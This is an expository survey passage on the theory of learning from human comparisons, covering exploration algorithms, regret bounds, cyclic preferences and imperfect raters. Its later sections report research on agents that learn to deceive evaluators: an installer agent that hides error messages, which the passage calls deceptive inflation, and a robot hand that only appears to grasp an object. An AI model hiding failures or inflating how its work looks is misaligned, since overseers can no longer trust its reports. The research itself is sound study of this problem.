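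Zhang and Ying tested the method on a small grid where actions sometimes have the opposite effect. Every algorithm received 1,000 pairs between updates, with 1,000 simulated answers for each pair. Their method's average return was 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, 1.71 for DPO with fresh comparisons and −4.13 for DPO on fixed data. The margins of error are about 0.09, so the advantage over the reward model is small. DPO on fixed data may have done poorly partly because of a poor reference policy, as well as the random transitions.

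### SP3O

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) replace random shifts with an ordinary gradient, and whole trajectories with short segments that may start from different states. They study an endless task in which a reward k steps later counts γᵏ as much, for some γ below 1. In their model, a person values a segment of L steps at the discounted reward of its first L − 1 steps plus γ^(L−1) times the expected future return from its last state and action if the agent keeps its current policy. This resembles the model of Marklund and Van Roy and, unlike the regret model, doesn't require the person to know how to act optimally. The person's estimate of the future return may be wrong by up to ν.

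The agent runs its current policy, and the program cuts the trajectories into segments and pairs them at random, favouring early segments. From people's votes on each pair it calculates a difference in value D. It then adjusts the policy to increase

D · (new probability of the first segment's actions / old probability) · (a similar ratio for the second segment)

averaged over the pairs. If the first segment was better, D is positive and its actions become more likely. The program limits how far the ratios can move from 1, so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy too much. In the second ratio it uses the policy from the previous update.

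Assmus and colleagues prove that the gradient computed from segments is exactly 1 − γᴸ times the gradient for the original task, if people's forecasts are right and the policy being adjusted is still the one that produced the segments. The forecast at the end of a segment accounts for everything that follows, and choosing segments by their discounted frequency gives each state its proper weight. After the first adjustment, the result is only approximate because the two policies differ.

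The best length of a segment depends on how good the forecasts are. If a person watches N steps in total, the error in the estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√(L·log(2/δ)/N)/(1 − γ) + γ^(L−1)·ν

Longer segments rely less on forecasts, but fewer segments fit in the same number of steps. With γ = 0.99, returns of up to 100, forecasts wrong by up to 20, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 20.6 for segments of 5 steps, 11.3 for 200 and 12.5 for 400. Experiments with a simulated running robot showed the same pattern, with longer segments working best when the rater could watch more steps.

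The main robot experiments used three simulated bodies and 100 training runs for each result. At the longest horizon, SP3O with at least one of three segment lengths beat the perturbation method, DPO with fresh comparisons, and P3O, an earlier policy-gradient method that compares whole trajectories. On the swimming robot, only SP3O improved as the horizon grew. The raters were programs, and their forecast was the reward that the robot later collected, which a person could not know. They gave 50 answers for each pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, SP3O uses 900 pairs per update, so 100 updates require 4.5 million answers.

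In the language experiment, SP3O trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, to write less toxic text. A classifier compared individual sentences instead of whole continuations. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did better than DPO with fresh comparisons and about as well as P3O. When the continuations grew to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two more slowly, although all three used the same total number of tokens in comparisons. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs feedback throughout training, which limits it to tasks where feedback is easy to collect.

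### Exploring with a changed DPO loss

The obvious way to use DPO online is to draw two answers from the current policy, ask which is better, and fit the policy again. This explores only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that it can fail with only two possible answers. If π₀ gives the better one a tiny probability, the learner may never see it. With some fixed probability, every policy falls short on the penalised objective by at least 1/8 for the first

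½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds

This is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss. In each round it compares an answer from the current policy with an answer ãᵢ from π₀, then picks the policy that minimises

L(π) + α · Σᵢ log π(ãᵢ)

where α ≥ 0 sets the strength of exploration. The added term lowers the probability of answers that π₀ already gives, so the policy has to put more probability on others. It is also a form of optimism. By the closed-form solution, r(s, a) − β log(π_β(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) equals the value of the prompt. A lower probability for the reference answers therefore corresponds to a higher implied value, and the algorithm picks a policy that promises a high value while still fitting the comparisons.

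With returns in [0, R], XPO comes within ε of the best penalised policy after about

(R + V)² · e^(4R) · C · log|Π|/ε² rounds

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, C is their coverability for whole trajectories, and V limits the size of β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)). The policy class must contain π_β, and the transitions must be deterministic but need not be known to the learner. The bound has no term that grows like e^(1/β), so a small β can also give a guarantee for unregularised reward. In the example with two answers, C is at most 2, however rarely π₀ gives the good one. Minimising the loss remains difficult because the added term makes it non-convex even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as β shrinks.

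### Avoiding exponential dependence on the reward range

The factor e^(4R) is 55 for R = 1 and about 490 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues considered exponential growth in R intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) that an online learner can avoid this growth by choosing better opponents.

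The factor arises in the same way as κ. Two answers with rewards of 10 and 11 both win almost every comparison with an answer of reward 0, so those comparisons provide little evidence of which is better. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 73% of the time. A fixed data set may contain only lopsided comparisons, but an online learner can choose closer ones.

The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about R stages. The opponent stays fixed within a stage, and an optimistic bonus rewards policies that might beat it more often. The policy found in one stage becomes the opponent in the next. A weak opponent is still useful because the best answer beats it almost every time, so a policy that wins nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy. If an answer is better than the opponent's by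 at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in the probability of winning, and the exponential factor disappears.

The number of comparisons needed is of order

d · R⁷ · log|F|/ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate reward functions and d the number of features in which the choice probabilities are linear. Leaving out the remaining factors, the dependence on R compares as follows:

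| R | e^(4R), XPO | R⁷, SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 128 |
| 5 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

SE-POPO's bound is for plain reward. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in a stage, while the divergence between the best policy and π₀ stays limited. The theorem covers one-step tasks (H = 1). In longer tasks with random transitions, well-matched policies can produce trajectories with very different returns, so a good opponent would not always make the comparison close.

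Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. They used a simplified bonus because generating fresh text for the original was too slow. On new prompts from the same source, SE-POPO beat the original model 73.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for repeated DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public test with a different judge, the length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order. The differences are small, but the ranking matches the theory's prediction.

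Li and Yan show two other ways that the choice of opponent can make optimistic methods fail. One involves VPO, a relative of XPO that draws both answers from the current policy. Suppose answer a₀ has reward 1, a₁ and a₂ have reward 0, and VPO measures its uncertainty mostly relative to a₀. Both a₁ and a₂ then look promising because nobody has compared them with a₀. VPO favours them and compares them with each other, which gives no information about a₀. With probability at least 16%, its shortfall stays at 1/2 or more for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward that the learner considers possible. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

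In the other example, one answer comes from π₀, as in XPO, and π₀ nearly always gives an answer with reward 0. The two good answers have rewards R and R − 2, and both beat the poor answer so consistently that the learner cannot tell which is better. If π₀ is concentrated enough on the poor answer, the shortfall can stay above 0.01 for e^R/2 rounds. The proof covers only a 1/64 chance of failure, but it shows that the exponential dependence does occur when opponents are chosen this way.

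Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, as Wu and Sun did for linear models, and measure optimism relative to the current policy. The opponent therefore improves along with the learner. For A possible answers, no prompts and β = 0, the regret after K rounds is at most of order

(A^(3/2)·r_max^(3/2) + A²·r_max)·√K

which is polynomial in every quantity. With a penalty, and a further assumption about how π₀ relates to human preferences, the regret on the penalised objective grows like K^((β+1)/(β+2)). At β = 0.02 the exponent is 0.505. Since A is 10^2,500 for answers of 500 tokens, the result explains which comparisons are useful but gives no usable number for text.

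### When regret grows only logarithmically

Regret on the penalised objective can grow much more slowly than √K. The closed-form solution gives the shortfall of any policy exactly:

J(π_β) − J(π) = β · KL(π, π_β)

If π is the solution for an estimated reward whose error at answer a is e(a), a Taylor expansion gives a shortfall of about Var(e)/(2β), where the variance is over answers drawn from π_β. Halving the errors therefore divides the shortfall by four. A constant error can't be detected from comparisons, but this does no harm because it doesn't affect the variance.

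Without a penalty for moving away from the reference, a small error in the estimated reward can make the learner switch completely from the best answer to a slightly worse one, so the shortfall can be as large as the error. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly with the reward, and near the optimum a small shift in probability has almost no first-order effect on the objective.

After t informative comparisons of a reward with d features, the squared error is of order d/t, leaving out κ. The penalised shortfall in round t is then about d/(2βt), and over K rounds this adds up to

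(d/(2β)) · log K

If the shortfall is proportional to the error, as it can be without a penalty, the total is about 2√(dK). For d = 10, β = 0.1 and K = 1 million rounds, the two totals are roughly 700 and 6,300. If K grows a hundredfold, they rise to about 920 and 63,000.

This calculation requires that comparisons remain informative. The penalty helps here, as it does with fixed comparisons, because every answer keeps at least a share e^(−R/β) of its probability under π₀, so a learner that follows its best estimate never stops trying any answer that π₀ can produce. But at R = 1 and β = 0.02, the guaranteed share is only 2 × 10⁻²². Growth may still be logarithmic in the long run, but the constant can be so large that the learner never reaches that stage, as with online DPO when π₀ rarely produces the good answer.

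Optimism can remove this constant when the learner receives numerical scores. If the estimated reward is never below the true one, the penalised shortfall is at most 1/(2β) times the average squared error over the current policy's answers, which are the ones that get scored. For linear rewards, these squared errors then add up to about d² times logarithms of K, so a factor of 1/β replaces e^(R/β). With comparisons, the result also depends on the opponent, as Li and Yan's examples show.

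Regret can even stay bounded if the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions that includes the true one. Suppose each comparison distinguishes every wrong candidate from the true reward as well as in the earlier example of 60% against 50%. Then the probability that a given wrong candidate still fits best after t comparisons is at most 0.995ᵗ. With 1,000 wrong candidates, the learner follows one of them in at most about 1,600 rounds on average, however long it runs. The penalty keeps the learner receiving such comparisons, provided that π₀ gives the answers that distinguish the candidates. If the reward has continuously adjustable weights, the estimate is never exactly right and regret keeps growing, though only logarithmically.

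None of this implies logarithmic regret on plain reward. In the first example of this section, with β = 0.5, the best penalised policy gives the good answer 45% of the time. A learner that uses it has no regret on the penalised objective but loses 0.55 of plain reward in every round, so its plain regret grows in proportion to K. In general, with H = 1,

plain shortfall ≤ penalised shortfall + β · log(1/π₀(best answer))

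The last term can exceed the whole reward range. For rewards in [0, 1] and β = 0.02, this happens when π₀ gives the best answer with probability below 2 × 10⁻²².

A smaller β reduces that term but increases the logarithmic bound, which contains 1/β. Over K rounds, the total is of order (d/β) log K + βK log(1/π₀(best answer)). Choosing β of order 1/√K minimises this total, which is then again of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. Achieving even this rate requires a learner whose constant grows no faster than 1/β.

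BSAD achieves logarithmic regret on plain reward in a different way. With its error probability set to 1/K, it finds the exact best policy after a number of episodes proportional to log K and uses that policy from then on. This works because every wrong action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount, with or without a penalty. When the gaps can be arbitrarily small, a learner can't distinguish near ties from real differences soon enough, and the worst-case regret on plain reward again grows like √K.

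## Raters who do not fit the model

Most of the guarantees so far assume one fixed reward and a known link function. If either assumption fails, a learner can collect unlimited answers and still settle on the wrong policy.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. They prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, B to C in 70% and C to A in 60%. No reward function fits these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

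According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles occur when people judge different comparisons by different qualities. Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which people choosing between gambles tended to take the larger prize when the odds were almost equal and the better odds when they clearly differed. They could therefore choose the larger prize at each step through a series of gambles, yet prefer the first gamble to the last. Tversky picked these subjects because a pilot session suggested they would choose this way, so the experiments show that cycles happen but not how common they are.

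A group can also produce a cycle when none of its members does. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A learner can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to the 80/70/60 cycle, but the result depends on how often people compared each pair. If they compared all pairs equally often, A gets the highest reward, 0.41 above the other two. The best policy under that reward always answers A, which loses to C 60% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, C gets the highest reward instead. If the model were correct, the mix of pairs would affect only the accuracy of the estimate.

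### The von Neumann winner

Without a reward there is no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues aim instead for the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. It solves

max_π min_π′ P(a trajectory from π is preferred to one from π′)

and always exists, provided that policies may choose at random. In the example it answers A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Against an opponent who always answers A, it wins

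1/3 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 0.2 + 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.5

of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and the result is the same against B and C. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin in the comparison that leaves it out. The margins above 50% are 20 points for B against C, 10 for C against A and 30 for A against B, which gives the ratio 2 : 1 : 3.

PbOP also searches for the von Neumann winner. If a reward exists and the environment is deterministic, this winner is the optimal policy. If outcomes are random, the two can differ, as with the gamble from the section on exploration. Wang and colleagues also mention an argument from voting theory. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in 2016 that choosing the von Neumann winner is the only rule with two consistency properties. Roughly, if two groups agree on a winner, it still wins when they merge, and adding near-copies of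 one option does not change how the others fare.

### Learning by self-play

Wang and colleagues turn the search into a game between two players. Each player controls a separate copy of the environment and sees only that copy. At the end of an episode, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory is preferred gets a point. An equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can gain by changing policy, gives a von Neumann winner.

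If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each player can run an existing algorithm for rewards that change between episodes. Such an algorithm guarantees low regret against any sequence of rewards, including one that a learning opponent produces. When both players have low average regret, the mixture of policies they have used is close to an equilibrium.

For a table of states, the learner finds a policy that no opponent beats with probability above 1/2 + ε/2 after a number of episodes of order S²AH³/ε². For linear transitions, the number is of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. Both methods run in polynomial time, and κ does not appear because the learner never converts choices into returns. But each episode requires a human answer. With the thermostat's 60 states and two actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives about 6 billion episodes. With ten features,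 the second gives about 10³². Both figures may be too high, because the algorithms behind these bounds allow for a reward at every step, whereas here only the last step gives one.

When people judge whole trajectories, the point can depend on anything that happened in either copy. The policies then need a memory, and the players can no longer treat the point as a reward for the final state. Wang and colleagues adapt an optimistic method that keeps every environment model and preference model that fits the data. The number of episodes still grows only as 1/ε², with factors for the complexity of the two model classes. The method is hard to compute because it has to search over all the remaining models and over policies with memory. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary single-agent algorithm could find the von Neumann winner.

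A language model that writes token by token falls under the easier case because its final state contains the entire text. The problem is still large, since S is then around 10^2,500.

### Generalized bilinear preferences

A learner in a large space needs a model that can represent cycles without a separate number for every pair. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study one for single answers to prompts:

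P(a preferred to b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b))

Here φ gives the d features of an answer to the current prompt, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition makes the score change sign when a and b swap places, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

Two features are enough to produce a cycle of preferences. If three answers are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the score for a pair is the sine of the angle from its first answer to its second. Each answer then beats the next one around the circle with probability σ(0.87) = 0.70. The model also includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards as a special case if one feature is constant.

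The objective is a game with a penalty. For a policy π against an opponent π′, the payoff is

P(π beats π′) − ψ(π)/η + ψ(π′)/η

where ψ is any strongly convex penalty, such as the KL divergence from a reference policy. Regret adds up how far each round's policy falls short of a payoff of 1/2 against its worst opponent. Earlier proofs of slowly growing regret relied on the closed-form solution that only the KL penalty has. Lee and colleagues prove for every strongly convex penalty that the shortfall is at most of order η times the squared error in Θ. An opponent can exploit an error in the estimate only by moving away from the learner's policy, and the penalty makes large moves expensive. The shortfall X therefore satisfies roughly X ≤ error · √(ηX), which gives X ≤ η · error².

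The regret bounds also need feature diversity. The learner must have an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of the feature space, with C_min as the average squared feature in the direction that varies least. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, 1/C_min is at least d. After K rounds, leaving out κ, constants and some logarithms, regret is at most the smaller of the two entries in each row:

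| Strategy | Using the penalty | Without using the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Play the equilibrium of the current estimate against an exploring opponent | ηd⁴(log K)²/C_min | d²√K/√C_min |
| Explore first, then keep one policy | √(ηrK)/C_min² | r^(1/3) K^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3) |

The matrix has rank at most 2r, and the explore-first strategy takes advantage of a low rank. Its bounds don't contain d explicitly, but they depend on the dimension through 1/C_min. For d = 10, r = η = 1 and the best possible C_min, the logarithmic bound exceeds K until tens of millions of rounds have passed, and it exceeds the explore-first bound until hundreds of billions have passed.

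Wu, Yang and colleagues had proved logarithmic regret for the same greedy approach without assuming feature diversity, but only for the KL penalty and with a factor of e^(9η), which is about 66 million at η = 2. Assuming feature diversity removes this factor. Lee and colleagues argue that developers already get diverse answers by sampling from several models or at several temperatures. Their regret counts only one of the two players, so the exploring opponent in the greedy strategy may give bad answers in every round without worsening the bound. The theorem also covers only one-step problems and assumes that the learner can compute the equilibrium.

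### Several imperfect raters

In a cycle the recorded preferences are at least the target. Shi and colleagues instead assume an ideal rater whose answers follow the true reward, and M actual raters who deviate from it. In every episode the agent runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy, and each rater says which trajectory is better. For each rater, the deviations from the ideal choice probability add up to at most ω over K episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

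max(√(K/M), ω), capped at K

For K = 10,000 the bound is, apart from constants and logarithms:

| Raters M | ω = 20 | ω = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 50 | 500 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 |
| 100 | 20 | 500 |

With ω = 20, adding raters beyond about 25 no longer lowers the bound, even though each rater deviates from the model by only 0.2 percentage points in an average episode. If the average deviation is five points, ω is 500, and even a second rater doesn't lower the bound.

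Averaging removes only errors that differ between raters. Suppose the ideal probability is 52% but every rater chooses the first trajectory with probability 48%, perhaps because they all favour longer answers. The typical error of the average vote is 0.50 with one rater, 0.064 with 100 and 0.040 with 10,000. It never falls below 0.04, and the votes converge on the wrong trajectory. The proof of the lower bound uses an extreme version in which one of two actions is better by ω/K but every rater votes by tossing a fair coin, so the learner gets no information however many raters there are. Biases in different directions would partly cancel, but the budget does not require the raters' biases to differ.

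Pooling can make matters worse. Shi and colleagues give an example in which an optimistic learner averages all the votes and allows only for random noise. Its regret is of order ω√K, or 2,000 in the case with ω = 20. The bias pushes the truth out of the learner's confidence set, and optimism then leads it to repeat the same mistake. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was still uncertain about, so a few biased answers about unfamiliar behaviour cannot change the estimate much. For linear rewards with d features and known transitions, its regret is at most about d√(K/M) + dω, which matches the lower bound in K, M and ω.

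The match does not hold when the transitions are unknown, though the paper's abstract does not mention this. If the transitions are a mixture of d_P known models, the bound gains a term H√(d_P³K). Increasing M does not reduce this term, because all the raters watch the same two trajectories. With d_P = 10 and H = 20, the term exceeds K until K reaches 400,000. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω, and nobody can measure ω without access to the ideal rater.

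Raters may also want different things. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), Ouyang and colleagues (2022) and Bai and colleagues (2022) reported agreement rates between 63% and 77% for comparisons of language-model outputs. Agreement would be 73% whether every rater chose the better answer with probability 84%, or 84% of raters always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such types of rater. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, but the middle answer is always B in the first and A in the second. If each person compares only one pair, no number of comparisons can distinguish the populations, but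 a few full rankings would.

### Raters who cannot see everything

Raters often share a bias because they all see the same incomplete record. In an early case that Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017, a simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object and appeared to be grasping it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while a person reads only the log. In an illustrative case, an installation succeeds half the time and is then worth 4. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, a failure with a hidden error −3, and not trying 0. An empty log can mean that the agent didn't try or that it hid a failure, and the person assigns probability p to a hidden failure.

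| Policy | True average | Average as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install, hide errors | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5p |
| Do not try | 0 | −3p |

If p is below 2/3, hiding errors looks best. More comparisons only strengthen this conclusion, because the learner is estimating the return the person believes in.

Lang and colleagues prove that such a result always involves one of two faults when each state produces a fixed observation. For any policy,

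apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the truly optimal one but is worse. Then either the overestimate of the return has grown, which is called deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk at the expense of the true return, which is called overjustification. For example, an agent overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted details to prove that it did the work. The same analysis covers DPO.

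One remedy is to model what the person believes when they see each log. In four small simulated tests, this led to the optimal policy three times, while standard training never did. In the fourth, the person's answers did not contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and comparisons reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the same ambiguity was present there. The method also requires the person's beliefs as an input. If no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

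### Learners who cannot see everything

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that has to infer the state, such as a dialogue system that can't observe what a user intends. After every observation, the learner uses a learned model of the environment to update its belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. It then averages the reward features over those probabilities and fits a Bradley–Terry model. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that raters answer according to the beliefs that the true model would give.

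For N comparisons and a linear reward with d features, the bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts. The sampling error is of order κ√(d/N). The other two parts, which come from mistaken beliefs and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable, are of order √b, where b bounds the average error in the beliefs. More comparisons do not shrink these two parts, and halving them requires cutting b to a quarter. Once N exceeds a number of order 1/b, the learner gains more from a better model of the environment than from more human answers.

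Belief errors must also fade instead of building up. Let p be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and q the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Zolnouri and Cayci require

(1 − p)(4 − 3q) < 1

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the left side is 0.68, and the accumulated error is at most about three times the error of a single step. In a deterministic environment where two states lead to different next states, p is zero and the condition fails for every q. The theorem therefore does not cover text generation, where each token leads to exactly one next state. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

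### Whether to keep the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model describes preferences among 100 answers with 99 differences in reward, while unrestricted preferences require 4,950 probabilities, one for each pair. The resulting reward works with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the rater sees everything, the returns can also be identified up to a shared constant.

The model can also be wrong without doing harm. Suppose people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, B to C in 80%, and A to C in 70%. Given the first two figures, the model would predict 94% for A over C. When fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it still ranks A first, B second and C third, which is enough to choose the best answer. The errors matter more when outcomes depend on chance.

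Direct evidence from people is limited. The human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected were good enough to train agents with a version of the model. The delivery-game experiment by Knox and colleagues suggests that people don't judge by summed reward, but it isn't evidence against the logistic link, because both models they compared used it.

The evidence against the model is stronger for artificial raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a property of Bradley–Terry and similar models, which treat preferences as one fixed ranking plus noise. In these models, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every combination of language model and data set in the study violated this by more than sampling noise could explain (p < 0.01). Developers who use language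 models as judges therefore have more reason to consider a model that allows cyclic preferences, though the result may not hold for people.

Such a model would not help with the software installer. If p is below 2/3, people who read the log do prefer an empty log to an error message, so the von Neumann winner of their recorded preferences hides its errors too.
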